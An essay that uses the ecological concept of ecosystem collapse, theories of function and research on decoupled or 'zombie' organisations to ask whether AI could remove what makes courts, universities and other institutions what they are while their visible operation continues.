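# Whether AI can destroy what institutions and information systems do while they still appear to work

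## What ecologists mean by collapse

To ecologists, an ecosystem collapses when it loses the features that made it the kind of ecosystem it was. Something always remains afterwards, such as soil, water, plants and often many of the same animals. Courts, universities, scientific journals and government offices, all of which AI is now changing, might likewise keep their staff and go on producing documents after losing what made them courts or universities. Whether the comparison is any good depends on the ecological concept, which is both more exact and more disputed than the everyday word "collapse" suggests.

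The usual example of ecosystem collapse is the Aral Sea in central Asia, once the world's fourth largest inland body of water. Two rivers feed it, and from 1911 to 1960 their inflow roughly balanced evaporation. Irrigation then took more and more of the river water, and the sea shrank and grew saltier. *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* (Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) used the sea as a worked example in proposing a way to rank ecosystems by their risk of collapse. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which also runs the Red List of threatened species, adopted the method as its official standard in 2014.

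For the Aral Sea, they used its condition from 1911 to 1960 as the reference state, the normal condition against which they measured loss. They assumed that the collapse happened sometime between 1976 and 1989, when most of the sea's plants and animals disappeared. They then compared the two periods using several indicators, which are measurable quantities used in place of something harder to observe directly.

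| Indicator | Reference state (1911–1960) | Range at collapse (1976–1989) | Compared with the reference state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish species | 20 | 4–10 | 20–50% |
| Commercial fish catch | 44,000 tonnes | 0 | 0% |
| Average salinity | 10 g/l | 14–30 g/l | 1.4–3 times |
| Volume | 1,089 km³ | 364–763 km³ | 33–70% |
| Surface area | 67,499 km² | 39,734–55,700 km² | 59–83% |

The bottom row shows that the sea still had between 59 and 83 per cent of its former surface area at collapse, so it still looked like a sea on a map. By then the fishery had gone, along with at least half of the fish species.

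Keith and colleagues also discuss which of these indicators is most reliable. Fish species and fish numbers are most closely tied to what defined the Aral Sea ecosystem. Volume is a fair substitute because it affects salinity, which determines which freshwater animals survive. Surface area is the easiest to measure, since anyone with satellite images can estimate it, but it has the loosest connection to the ecosystem and is the least informative. An observer who relied on it would have kept seeing a large, if shrinking, lake.

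### The definition

*Guidelines for the application of IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*, the IUCN's 2024 manual for assessors by Keith, Ferrer-Paris and colleagues, gives the current definition of collapse. An ecosystem has collapsed when it is virtually certain that every occurrence of it has lost its defining features, living or non-living, and that it no longer sustains its "characteristic native biota". The manual calls this "a transformation of identity".

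The phrase about biota matters most, and it excludes much of what lives in a place. A species belongs to the characteristic biota if it distinguishes the ecosystem from others, or if other species depend on what it does, as fish and invertebrates depend on the corals that build a reef. A rare visitor that is more common elsewhere meets neither condition, so its disappearance isn't evidence of collapse. An ecosystem can therefore collapse in two ways. Most of its distinguishing species can disappear, or the species that others depend on can become scarce and stop producing a new generation. In the second case, the ecosystem may have collapsed even though many of its characteristic species still live in it.

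An ecosystem collapses only when it moves outside its normal range of variation. Some wetlands dry out and refill over a period of years, and some forests burn and regrow over a century, without collapsing. Keith and colleagues say the transition can be gradual or sudden, with or without a tipping point.

Ecosystem collapse is naturally compared to extinction, and the scheme borrows its categories (Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered) from the Red List of species. But a species is extinct when its last member dies, and ecosystems have no equivalent count that reaches zero. As Keith and colleagues put it in the manual, "Unlike species, ecosystems do not disappear"; they turn into something else. The Aral Sea, for example, became a set of salty lakes and a desert plain.

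Ecosystem collapse has no natural zero point, so someone has to decide how much change is too much. They do this by setting a collapse threshold, the value of an indicator at which the system counts as collapsed. The scheme gives this threshold as a range, which for the surface area of the Aral Sea is 39,734 to 55,700 km². The old ecosystem still exists if the area is above that range and is gone if the area is below it, while within the range it may or may not have collapsed.

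Measurement error comes on top of this. Write $x$ for the true value of the indicator, which a survey can only estimate, and $L$ and $U$ for the lower and upper bounds of the threshold. For an indicator where low values are bad,

$$P(x > U) \;\le\; P(\text{the ecosystem persists}) \;\le\; P(x > L).$$

Suppose a survey leaves a 30 per cent chance that $x$ lies above $U$ and a 50 per cent chance that it lies between $L$ and $U$. The chance that the ecosystem survives is then between 30 and 80 per cent. Better surveys can reduce the doubt about $x$ but not the gap between $L$ and $U$, which comes from doubt about what collapse would consist of. If $x$ lies in that gap, more data will not settle whether the ecosystem survives.

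### When the new system looks like the old one

By 2005, the damage to the Aral Sea was obvious without an indicator. Collapse is harder to recognize when the ecosystem still resembles what it was before. The manual by Keith and colleagues gives two examples, both from Australia.

One example is the mountain ash forest in the Central Highlands of Victoria, which Burns and colleagues (2015) studied. Much of its characteristic wildlife depends on large old trees. Birds and marsupials nest in the hollows, and invertebrates live under the loose bark and in the deep litter below. When logging thins the old trees past a critical density, those animals disappear. The smaller trees that remain still form a forest, and a visitor might well notice nothing wrong.

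The old trees are not quickly replaced because most of the forest is too young to form hollows. Lindenmayer and Sato (2018), in *Hidden collapse is driven by fire and logging*, drew on decades of monitoring in the same forests. Mountain ash trees do not start to form hollows until they are about 120 years old, and the hollows that animals use are often in trees older than 190. Stands aged 80 or younger dominate about 98.8 per cent of the forest, so new hollow trees will not appear before 2065, and perhaps not until 2130, while the existing ones keep falling down. Field teams followed 1,129 hollow-bearing trees at 156 sites, and the population almost halved between 1997 and 2011. Simulations project that less than a tenth of the 1997 number will remain by 2067, with a steep fall even if there is no further fire or logging. The share of sites occupied by marsupials that need the hollows has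 already fallen by 50 to 65 per cent.

Lindenmayer and Sato use "hidden collapse" to describe a forest that looks intact although its collapse has become almost inevitable. The term is easy to confuse with the example in the manual, but here the forest as a whole has not collapsed yet. The modelling by Burns and colleagues is also a forecast. They ran 39 scenarios and found a 92 to 99.99 per cent chance of collapse by 2067, according to Wood Review's *Mountain Ash Forest*. Lindenmayer and Sato expect the final result to be visible, since acacia shrubland would probably replace the tall eucalypts.

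An observer can miss two kinds of loss. A patch of regrowth may still pass for the old forest after losing its defining animals, and the observer has to look for those animals to notice that they are gone. A whole forest may also look healthy, with most of its parts in place, when nothing is growing up in time to replace the parts that matter. The observer has to look at the ages of the trees to see that loss coming, because a list of the species present today would not help much.

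The manual's other example is a shrubland on the summits of the Stirling Range, in the far southwest of the country. Barrett and Yates (2015), in *Risks to a mountain summit ecosystem with endemic biota in southwestern Australia*, describe a dense thicket with many species that grow nowhere else. A soil pathogen, *Phytophthora cinnamomi*, eliminates whole groups of these plants, and the thicket is replaced by another shrubland with a similar structure but different species and workings. Barrett and Yates found that historical sources and long-term monitoring were critical to detecting this change. If the replacement resembles the original, the present vegetation shows few signs that anything is missing, so the evidence has to come from records begun earlier.

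They rated the thicket Critically Endangered, one step short of Collapsed, because of its naturally small range and the impact of the pathogen. Sensitive species still grow in some parts of it. Both lookalikes are therefore local collapses within ecosystem types that still exist elsewhere. *Operationalising the concept of ecosystem collapse for conservation practice*, by Newton, Britton and colleagues, reviewed the sixty or so Red List assessments then published and found only one ecosystem rated Collapsed, the Aral Sea, where the change was plain to see. The evidence is thin, but it is enough to establish that an ecosystem can lose its identity and keep its appearance, at least in patches.

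Both cases also depend heavily on how ecologists describe the original. If the Victorian forest is "a stand of tall eucalypts", regrowth is the same forest at a younger age and nothing has collapsed, but if it is a forest of old trees and the animals that live in them, regrowth is something else. Ecologists can't choose between those descriptions by measurement, so the scheme requires assessors to write down the defining features before they assess anything.

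### Identity, function and services

The IUCN scheme distinguishes between an ecosystem's identity, function and services, which popular accounts of collapse tend to conflate. Identity consists of the features that define the ecosystem's type: its characteristic species, its physical environment, the processes that connect them and the area they occupy. Function is what goes on inside the ecosystem, such as nutrient cycling, predation or the germination of seedlings. Services are the benefits that people get from it. The mountain ash forests, for example, provide most of the water for about 4.5 million people in Melbourne, store a great deal of carbon and support timber and tourism businesses.

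The three don't always rise and fall together. People diverted water from the Aral Sea's two rivers to irrigate fields, so they were getting more benefit from the rivers while the sea's ecosystem collapsed. A logged forest continues to supply timber after the possums have left.

Keith and colleagues considered a Red List that would track all three but decided against it, mainly because services are a poor guide to what lives in a place. Several species may do the same job, so a service can continue at full strength while some of them die out. A small fall in the numbers of one species can also cut off a service before any species has gone. People in different places value different things, so it is unclear whose benefit should count. And because a change that improves a service can harm wildlife, an ecosystem could be rated both better and worse off after the same change under a single test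 that mixed biodiversity with services. The loss of characteristic species is bad for conservation wherever it happens, so they made that the test. Changes in function count as evidence only when they threaten those species.

*The IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* (Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2015) later defended the scheme on grounds of simplicity as well, because estimating the risk to an ecosystem is a separate task from deciding how much its services are worth.

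Not every ecologist accepts this. Newton and colleagues propose a definition under which a substantial, lasting and abrupt loss of biodiversity, functions "and / or services" amounts to collapse. Under this definition, an ecosystem could collapse by ceasing to be useful, even if it remained the same type of ecosystem. That may suit a local land manager whose neighbours depend on it for their living. The drawback is that whether an ecosystem has collapsed then depends on what people want from it, and the answer would change if they wanted something else.

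The IUCN version does not define a system by its services, so neither a steady supply of them nor a drop in supply proves whether the system has survived or collapsed.

### Objections to the concept

While the IUCN was still deciding whether to adopt the scheme, the conservation scientists Boitani, Mace and Rondinini (2015) advised it to reconsider. In *Challenging the Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*, they argued that there is no consistent way to classify ecosystems, that collapse is not analogous to extinction, and that the scheme's criteria and thresholds lack a scientific basis.

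Ecologists have long disagreed about what counts as an ecosystem. Some think of it as a piece of the earth's surface, others as the surroundings of whatever organism they study, wherever it goes. Newton, in *Ecosystem Collapse and Recovery*, recalls an ecologist who complained in 1969 that he could not define an ecosystem that a seagull would fit into. The disagreement matters because the choice of unit can change the result of an assessment, as Keith and colleagues acknowledge in their manual. If assessors treat a group of related ecosystems as a single unit when some are nearly gone and others are healthy, they may give the group a middling rating of "Vulnerable" that hides the ones about to disappear.

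Keith and colleagues answered in 2015 that governments in Europe, the Americas, Africa and Australia had been listing threatened ecosystems for decades. In Australia, the listings had survived hostile court challenges when they described an ecosystem's defining features well enough. They added that species are less tidy than they look, because biologists lump and split them differently from one branch of life to another, and most taxonomic revisions move the boundaries. This seems a fair reply, since it shows that people can work with fuzzy units. But it does not show that there is one right way to draw them, and an assessor who wanted a particular answer would still have some room to get it.

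The two sides are closer on extinction than they sound, since the scheme's designers had said from the start that ecosystems transform and do not vanish, which was the whole reason they gave the threshold two bounds. The manual adds that species modellers similarly set "quasi-extinction" at a small population somewhat above zero. But Boitani, Mace and Rondinini also argued, as Newton and colleagues set out, that a declining ecosystem may be heading for any of several end states, and that people may disagree about which of them are bad. Widening the range around the threshold does not address that. Newton (2021), in *Strengthening the Scientific Basis of Ecosystem Collapse Risk Assessments*, concluded that the 2015 reply had not fully dealt with the difficulties over collapse itself.

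Newton also objects to the word "collapse" because every dictionary he consulted ties it to sudden change, while the IUCN definition does not specify a speed. He thinks it is arguably deceptive to use such an alarming term for a slow decline, and would prefer "transformation". He is probably right about how the word sounds in a headline, but the mountain ash forest is losing its old trees over a century or more, and the slow pace will not make the loss any smaller.

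The dispute over thresholds involves two kinds of number. The first kind separates categories of risk. A decline of 30 per cent over fifty years makes an ecosystem Vulnerable, 50 per cent makes it Endangered and 80 per cent Critically Endangered. Keith and colleagues defended these cut-offs as practical choices, and the manual describes them as partly utilitarian, spaced to spread ecosystems informatively across the categories. That is good enough for a ranking, which doesn't need a theoretical basis for each cut-off.

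The objection has more force against the collapse threshold for a particular ecosystem, because that threshold is supposed to mark a real difference between one kind of thing and another. *Using multiple lines of evidence to assess the risk of ecosystem collapse*, an assessment of the Mesoamerican Reef, counts the reef as collapsed when live coral covers less than 1 per cent of it. The assessors acknowledge that the choice of threshold can affect the outcome, and they repeated the analysis with other thresholds, including a strict zero, to see how much it mattered. Newton reports that the threshold for mangroves is often unknown, which has held up assessments.

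The critics have shown that collapse is a conditional idea, but not that it is an empty one. A verdict of collapse always depends on the choice of unit, the description of what defines that unit, and the threshold. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about any of these. The sensible response is to publish the choices and check whether reasonable changes to them would alter the verdict, as the reef assessors did.

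### From ecosystems to courts and universities

Applying the idea to human affairs requires a few more terms. A socio-technical system is the people, rules and technology that together produce a result, such as a court system or an online encyclopedia. An institution is the shared rules, roles and norms of a field of activity, such as law or science. An organisation is a particular body that works within an institution, such as a single court or university. Nominal operation is a system's visible activity (its staff, procedures, documents and output), whether or not the system still does what it must do to count as a system of that kind.

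A court system's nominal operation is roughly like the Aral Sea's surface area, in that it is easy to observe but only loosely tied to what matters. The analogy is weaker when it comes to purpose. Conservationists could use characteristic species as their test because they had already agreed that biodiversity was the thing to protect, and nobody had to decide what a lake is for. Courts and universities do have purposes, but people disagree about what they are. If those purposes can be settled well enough to work with, the question about AI has the same form as the question about the regrown forest. Can AI remove what makes a system a court system, a science or a public record while nominal operation continues, and what would an observer have to look at to find out?

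## What an institution is for, and who decides

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", in which they include the rule of law, higher education and the free press. Their conclusion in *How AI Destroys Institutions* depends on their view that such institutions get their purpose from things like transparency, cooperation and accountability. Someone who thinks courts exist to reach correct verdicts cheaply could agree with much of what they say about AI and still expect it to improve courts.

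Any claim that an institution has lost its defining function therefore needs an account of where functions come from. Philosophers have developed several, mostly by debating the functions of organs such as hearts and kidneys, and sociologists have added another. The accounts differ on whether something can lose its function and keep running, and under one of them this is hardly possible.

### Failing at a function and losing it

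In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. According to *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993), much of the writing on functions over the next twenty years refined Wright's idea, though several of the writers denied that they were refining it.

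As it stands, the idea counts too many things as functions. *Functional explanation*, a course page from the University of Hong Kong, includes a well-known counterexample in which a pebble props up a rock in a stream. The current would wash the pebble away if the rock were not on top of it. So the pebble is there because it props up the rock, but propping up rocks is surely not its function.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines function by ancestry instead. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and it exists because they did that job. This excludes the pebble, which isn't a copy of anything, and Millikan means the definition to cover many customs and tools as well as hearts. Suppose people copied the first law schools because those schools produced competent lawyers. A law school that opened last year on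 the same pattern then has the function of producing competent lawyers, whatever its staff actually do.

The great merit of this account is that it allows for failure. A can opener that won't open a can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Failure can even be the usual result. For example, most mating displays may attract no mate. So a system can easily run without performing its function, but it can hardly lose that function, because the function is the standard by which we judge that it has failed. A court that had not decided a case honestly for thirty years would be a very bad court, but still a court. This fits badly with the IUCN definition, which treats collapse as a change of identity.

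The function can change over a longer period. If people go on founding law schools for another century because the diplomas impress clients, the function of the later schools will be to impress clients. Under Wright's version, the function would change sooner, because it depends on what keeps the institution there now.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thought it a mistake to use functions to explain why a thing is there at all, unless somebody put it there on purpose. In science they explain how a larger system manages to do what it does. On an assembly line, a worker's function is whatever part of their work an engineer would mention in explaining how the line turns out the product. In slightly simplified form, $x$ has the function of doing $F$ in a system $s$, relative to an analysis $A$ of how $s$ is able to do $G$, just in case

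1. $x$ is able to do $F$ in $s$, and
2. $A$ adequately explains how $s$ is able to do $G$, partly by appealing to $x$'s ability to do $F$.

Condition 1 excludes the broken can opener. Cummins knew that people often use "function" to mean what a thing is meant to do, but he set this sense aside. He gave social institutions as an example of something whose real function may well differ from its intended one.

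Losing a function is an ordinary event on this account. Cummins's example is a small organ that freshwater protozoans use to pump out excess water. If they moved successfully to the sea, they would have no excess water to remove, and the organ would lose its function although it was still there. Pigeons' wings, however, would still have the function of enabling flight even if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, or harmed them a little, because pigeons would still fly. By the same reasoning, a court that settles disputes keeps that function even if its rulings are bad for the country.

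A system can also lose a part and go on doing everything it did before. Cummins points out that artificial pumps have kept blood circulating in place of hearts. A part may stop doing one job and start doing another. If the clerks in an office stop copying documents and start checking them, they lose their old function, but the office may work as well as ever.

Whether that counts as a loss depends on which system the observer has in mind, and which of its abilities. Cummins gives little help with this choice. A lawyer explaining how a country settles disputes and a political scientist explaining how its ruling party stays in power might assign different functions to the same court, and both could be right. Cummins mainly requires the explanation to show how simple abilities combine into a complicated one. His definition also implies that a whole society has no function to lose, unless it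 is part of something larger.

### Acceptance, purpose and side effects

Courts and universities, unlike hearts, are human inventions. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle describes money, marriages and governments as "things that exist only because we believe them to exist". A banknote can buy bread because people accept a rule of the form "X counts as Y in C" (this piece of paper counts as money in this country), not because of its chemistry. In *What Is an Institution?*, Searle (2007) defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create facts of this kind. He uses the term "status function" for what the new status lets a person or object do.

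Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, explains the idea with a story about a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones, but people still stay on their own side because everyone accepts the line as a boundary.

On this account, a status function cannot disappear while everyone still accepts it, so a degree remains a degree as long as everyone honours it. When acceptance ends, the visible system tends to collapse too, which is how Searle explains the fall of the Soviet bloc in 1989. But acceptance maintains only the status, and does not ensure that someone with a chemistry degree knows any chemistry. An institution can therefore stop doing its job and still keep its form for as long as people accept it.

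Critics doubt that acceptance is this powerful. The philosopher Francesco Guala points out that people can be wrong about their own institutions; everyone might go on believing that a worthless currency was money. Seumas Miller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* entry, gives the example of a skilled surgeon who can transplant hearts even in a country that has banned transplants and recognizes nobody as a transplant surgeon. The ability to operate comes before any licence, and a licence cannot supply it. Searle's theory seems most convincing for money and boundaries, which work mainly because people accept them, and less so for medicine or teaching.

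Miller's own account starts from an end that the members of an institution share and that none of them could reach alone. The institution's rights and duties rest largely on the good it produces, such as health from hospitals or security from the police. He suggests that the end of universities is perhaps to discover and spread knowledge. An end can be unspoken, or dormant for a time, and still be the institution's end. Miller also separates what an institution does in practice from what it may legitimately do. One actual function of a corrupt police force might be to enrich its officers, but that would not make the function legitimate. On this account, an institution can lose its function and keep running, and it is a serious accusation to say that one has done so.

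Many employees work only for the pay and don't care about the institution's purpose. Miller allows for this, since people can act together for private reasons. Who decides which goods count is a harder question. Miller appeals to human needs, but people who agree that everyone needs justice may still disagree about whether a particular court provides it.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, separates what people intend from what their actions bring about. If a consequence helps a group adapt, he calls it a manifest function when people intended it and a latent function when nobody intended or recognized it. His best-known example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremonies don't bring rain, but they regularly bring together the group's scattered members, which may strengthen their sense of belonging. An outsider who missed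 this might put the ceremonies down to superstition or inertia.

Merton wanted to explain why an institution continues after failing at its stated purpose, and he would look for whatever else it does. Courts, for example, may also help unite a community. Merton quotes the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who thought that few things unite a community as much as hostility towards lawbreakers. A court that convicted people at random could presumably have the same effect, at least until someone noticed. The distinction between an institution's stated purpose and its other effects is also a reason for caution about reforms, because a reform can make an institution better at its stated purpose while removing a benefit that nobody knew about and so nobody measures.

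### Two hard cases

A university could stop teaching but still admit students, collect their fees and award them degrees three years later, and employers could honour those degrees as they always have. A judge could sign rulings drafted by an AI system without reading them, and the rate of wrong rulings could fall. The accounts of what an institution is for lead to different conclusions about whether the university and the court still work.

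| Account | The university that teaches nothing | The judge who signs unread rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | It still has the function of teaching and is failing at it | The signature still has the function of showing that a judge decided, and is failing at it |
| Cummins | It has lost its part in training people but may still help employers to sort them | The software has taken over the judge's part, and the courts may settle disputes as well as before |
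| Searle | The degrees are real while people accept them | The rulings are real while people accept them |
| Miller | It has stopped producing the good that justified it | The answer depends on whether the good is a correct ruling or a decision by a responsible person |
| Merton | Its stated purpose has gone, and unstated ones may be keeping it open | Its stated purpose is better served, and unstated ones may have gone unnoticed |

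In the university example, a lot depends on why employers still honour the degrees. They may not know that the teaching has stopped, in which case the degrees are valued only for the university's old reputation and will lose that value when employers find out. Or they may know and not mind, because the university selects able eighteen-year-olds and a degree shows who was selected. That is a useful service, but an entrance exam could provide it for much less than three years of fees. Students learn nothing in either case, and in a subject like surgery, patients would soon suffer as a result.

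This is a very clear case of lost function. Searle's account explains how the institution's outward form survives, which doesn't really count against this. Millikan's view is harder to reconcile with it, because she would still count a university that fails to teach as a university. One solution is to add Cummins's requirement that a thing be able to perform its function. A university that cancels its lectures for a term is only failing, because it could start them again. But if it has dismissed its lecturers and has no one left who could teach, it has lost the function, even if it is still called a university.

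The unread rulings are a harder case. The falling error rate depends on who counts the errors. If an error is a ruling that a higher court overturns, and the judges of that court have started signing drafts from the same software, the rate could fall to zero without any improvement in the rulings. So suppose that independent reviewers count the errors and that the improvement is real.

To anyone who thinks courts exist to produce correct rulings, the judge is then like a heart whose work an artificial pump has taken over. The judge has lost a function, but the court system hasn't, and fewer people suffer from mistakes. This is a strong argument, and a defendant whom the old system would have wrongly convicted would have every reason to accept it. But some roles consist partly of a relation to other people. Miller's example of such a role is a judge, who necessarily stands in an adjudicative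 relation to the defendant, and it is hard to see how someone who has not read the case could do that. Lawyers who think a court owes the losing side reasons from a person who can answer for them would say the court has lost something essential, however good the drafts are. Mathematicians face a similar choice over correct proofs that no human understands.

A further fall in the error rate would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what a court is for. Similarly, better surveys can't settle whether an ecosystem has collapsed when its indicator lies between the two bounds of its collapse threshold. But some of the remaining questions have factual answers. Judges who read their cases may notice that a law keeps producing absurd results, or that one police station's witnesses all use the same phrases. If noticing such problems is a latent function of reading cases, a count of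 wrong rulings could miss its loss, and someone would have to check whether the problems still came to light. It also matters whether the parties know how their cases are decided. If they accept the rulings only because they falsely believe a judge has weighed their case, the court may lose its authority when a newspaper reports the truth.

### Where the comparison with ecosystems weakens

An institution usually has several purposes, and people disagree about which are essential. Guala has argued that same-sex unions are marriages because they perform the functions of marriage. Miller replies that the Catholic Church would deny that they perform those functions, since it counts procreation among them. Listing what marriages actually do would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what marriage ought to do.

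Choosing a reference state also involves more of a value judgment. Some earlier sociologists treated society as an organism and each institution as an organ that served the whole. They sometimes equated society's health with its staying as it was, and critics accused them of building conservatism into the theory. Treating the courts of 2020 as normal and every departure from them as damage invites the same criticism, because those courts were slow and too expensive for many people to use.

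Institutions contain people who read what others write about them, so a report on an institution can change it, whereas a survey of the Aral Sea had no effect on the fish. On Searle's account, a widely believed report that a university's degrees are worthless could do much to make them so. The same report might also shame the university's leaders into hiring lecturers. Unlike a lake, an institution also has office-holders who can revise its purpose. Miller notes that institutions often need to give them the discretion to rethink old rules and ends, and sometimes to add new ones, because circumstances change and no rulebook covers everything.

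An organisation can even give up its main purpose openly and carry on. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and it became known by the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. It paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. The foundation had more or less achieved its purpose, but it still had its volunteers and was good at raising money. In 1958 it announced that it would turn to birth defects, and it later took up premature birth.

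If fighting polio was the March of Dimes' defining function, the foundation lost that function by succeeding at it. Yet "collapse" seems the wrong word, because the leaders said what they were doing and donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. By contrast, a visitor to the regrown forest in Victoria may take it for the old one because nobody has told them otherwise. The judge's unread rulings are more like the forest, as long as the judge keeps quiet about them. If a parliament debated the practice and passed a law allowing it, the case would be somewhat more like the March of Dimes.

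It would not move all the way, because a defendant cannot take their case elsewhere as a donor can take their money. A change made openly can also still do harm. A parliament could vote publicly to have judges take instructions from the ruling party. The judges might follow the new law scrupulously, but people with a case against the government would no longer have an independent court to hear it.

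## Institutions that kept their form and lost their function before AI

Some real schools have come close to the invented example of a university that awards degrees without teaching. In 1996 researchers visited government schools in rural parts of several Indian states and found 48 per cent of the teachers absent. In 2001 the national government launched a programme that paid for more teachers, better buildings and more training. Enrolment rose, and many schools got better premises. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48 per cent. A separate nationwide survey found no systematic improvement in children's reading and arithmetic.

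Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use these schools to ask how a government can spend years on reform without becoming able to do the job. Theirs is one of four lines of research, all older than today's AI systems, on how an organisation can keep running without performing its function. The four differ on whether the organisation ever performed it, which matters here because only an organisation that once worked can have collapsed.

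### Structures that win approval

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that modern organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles and written procedures because other people think a proper organisation should have them. The usual explanation in the 1970s was that these structures coordinate complicated work, but researchers who watched organisations from the inside kept finding that staff broke the rules, that many decisions were never carried out, and that inspections were too vague to control anything.

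A company might hire economists whose projections nobody reads or believes, because investors are more comfortable with a plan that includes projections. It might also put up No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone obeys them, because a company without them looks negligent. Such practices give the company legitimacy, which brings it money and protects it from criticism, even if they do nothing for the work itself.

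Official structures can also get in the way of the work, and close inspection would expose this. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations deal with the problem by "decoupling", which means separating the official structure from what people do all day and avoiding any comparison between the two. They keep goals vague and count activities instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's words, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." Managers also leave the work to professionals and do not watch them.

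Outsiders go along with this. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to take credentials at face value because that is more predictable than checking them. Governments keep funding schools and hospitals almost automatically, whether or not students learn and patients recover.

Decoupling should be most common where the output is hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car, and a manufacturer whose cars don't start will soon get complaints, but nobody can inspect a high-school graduate in the same way. An organisation can also shift over time towards output that is harder to judge. Meyer and Rowan thought American schools had done this by replacing specific training, which people judged strictly on efficiency, with vaguer services that people judged by certificates.

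All of this is theory, illustrated with examples. Meyer and Rowan suggested tests, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms that attach econometric projections to their plans, but reported no results. They also took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. A nurse may ignore the official procedure because she has a better one, and Meyer and Rowan expected committed staff to make things work behind the scenes. So a gap between the rulebook and the work doesn't prove that the work has stopped, but it does mean that if the work stopped, there would be little warning from the rulebook or the people who rely on it.

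### Copying a state that works

Pritchett and colleagues applied a related idea to poor countries. They call it "isomorphic mimicry" when an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one elsewhere and gains legitimacy from the resemblance, although it can't do what the original does.

In the Solomon Islands, then recovering from violent conflict, an international mission paid millions of dollars each for a modern courthouse and a modern jail. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing and magistrates rarely visited. In a less extreme case, Mozambique's system for managing public money scored better on a test designed by donors than those of all other African countries except South Africa and Mauritius. The country averaged a B for its laws and formal procedures but a C for putting them into practice, and what happened to the money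 after the budget passed was largely unknown. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

The copied form also protects the organisation from reform, because each failure has a respectable remedy that does not fix the underlying problem. Suppose a health ministry is not getting nurses into villages. The government can adopt a better policy, which the same ministry will fail to carry out. It can train the nurses, but they will return to the same ministry. A donor can set up its own clinics, which may work well but cost too much to extend nationwide. Or everyone can spend more, on the grounds that a ministry with the same organisation chart works in Denmark. Each remedy takes years, and donors encourage these remedies by measuring their own success by money spent, training sessions held and reforms adopted. Meanwhile the ministry may face tasks that are too hard for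 it, which Pritchett and colleagues call "premature load bearing".

To show how slowly governments become more capable, they put countries on a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore). If a country scores $c$ after $n$ years of independence, and it started at 1, it has gained an average of $(c-1)/n$ points a year. At that pace, the number of years it still needs to reach Singapore's level is

$$T = \frac{10-c}{(c-1)/n} = \frac{n(10-c)}{c-1}.$$

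Myanmar scored 2.5 after sixty years, a gain of 0.025 points a year. At that rate, it would need another 300 years. Averaged over three different indices, the fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years, and the next-weakest group would need 209.

Pritchett and colleagues point out that assuming every country started at the bottom of the scale is generous, because it makes past progress look as fast as it could have been. But when $c$ is close to 1, a tiny change in the score moves the answer by centuries, and the three indices put Haiti 583, 640 and 4,080 years away. So "672 years" is probably best read as "hardly moving". A second set of scores, covering 1985 to 2009, supports that reading, since the median country made no progress on either bureaucratic quality or corruption.

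None of these numbers measures mimicry. Poverty and war could also keep a government weak for decades, and Pritchett and colleagues say they want to explain how states go on failing, not why. Their case that mimicry contributes rests mainly on examples. They also give a good example of the reverse, a country that gets the function without the usual form. The Dutch government has no large central service to run schools and mostly pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice. Dutch pupils do at least as well as the average for rich countries.

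### Organisations that only survive

The Arab Maghreb Union, a trade organisation of North African states, held no meeting of its heads of state for almost twenty years after 1994, but it never formally closed. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray studied how common such cases are among seventy international organisations that aimed at free trade among their members. She classified them year by year from 1948 to 2013, by whether each was active and whether its members traded as much as expected.

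For the second part she used a gravity model, a standard tool that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. If $T_{ij}$ is the actual trade between members $i$ and $j$, and $\hat{T}_{ij}$ is the predicted trade, the organisation's score for the year is

$$R = \sum_{i<j} \left(T_{ij} - \hat{T}_{ij}\right).$$

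| Class | Activity that year | Trade among members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | At least one meeting | $R \ge 0$ | About 52% |
| Zombie | Still meeting or still listed as active | $R < 0$ | Nearly 38% |
| Dead | Inactive, or missing from the *Yearbook of International Organizations* | Any | About 10% |

The shares run across all the years, so the same organisation can be alive in one decade and a zombie in the next.

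To count as alive, an organisation needs only one meeting a year and members that trade as much as they would be expected to without any agreement. That trade may have nothing to do with the organisation, since most countries belong to several agreements at once. The zombie class, in turn, can include organisations that do useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States never did much for trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Gray's trade score misses that, although she tried to allow for such cases in separate tests. The line between zombie and dead can also be unclear, and Nolte (2022), in *A new Unasur*, reports that opinions are divided on whether the Union of South American Nations is a zombie or dead. The 38 per cent is therefore a rough estimate, but even if the true share were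 half that, nearly a fifth of the sample would be operating while achieving little.

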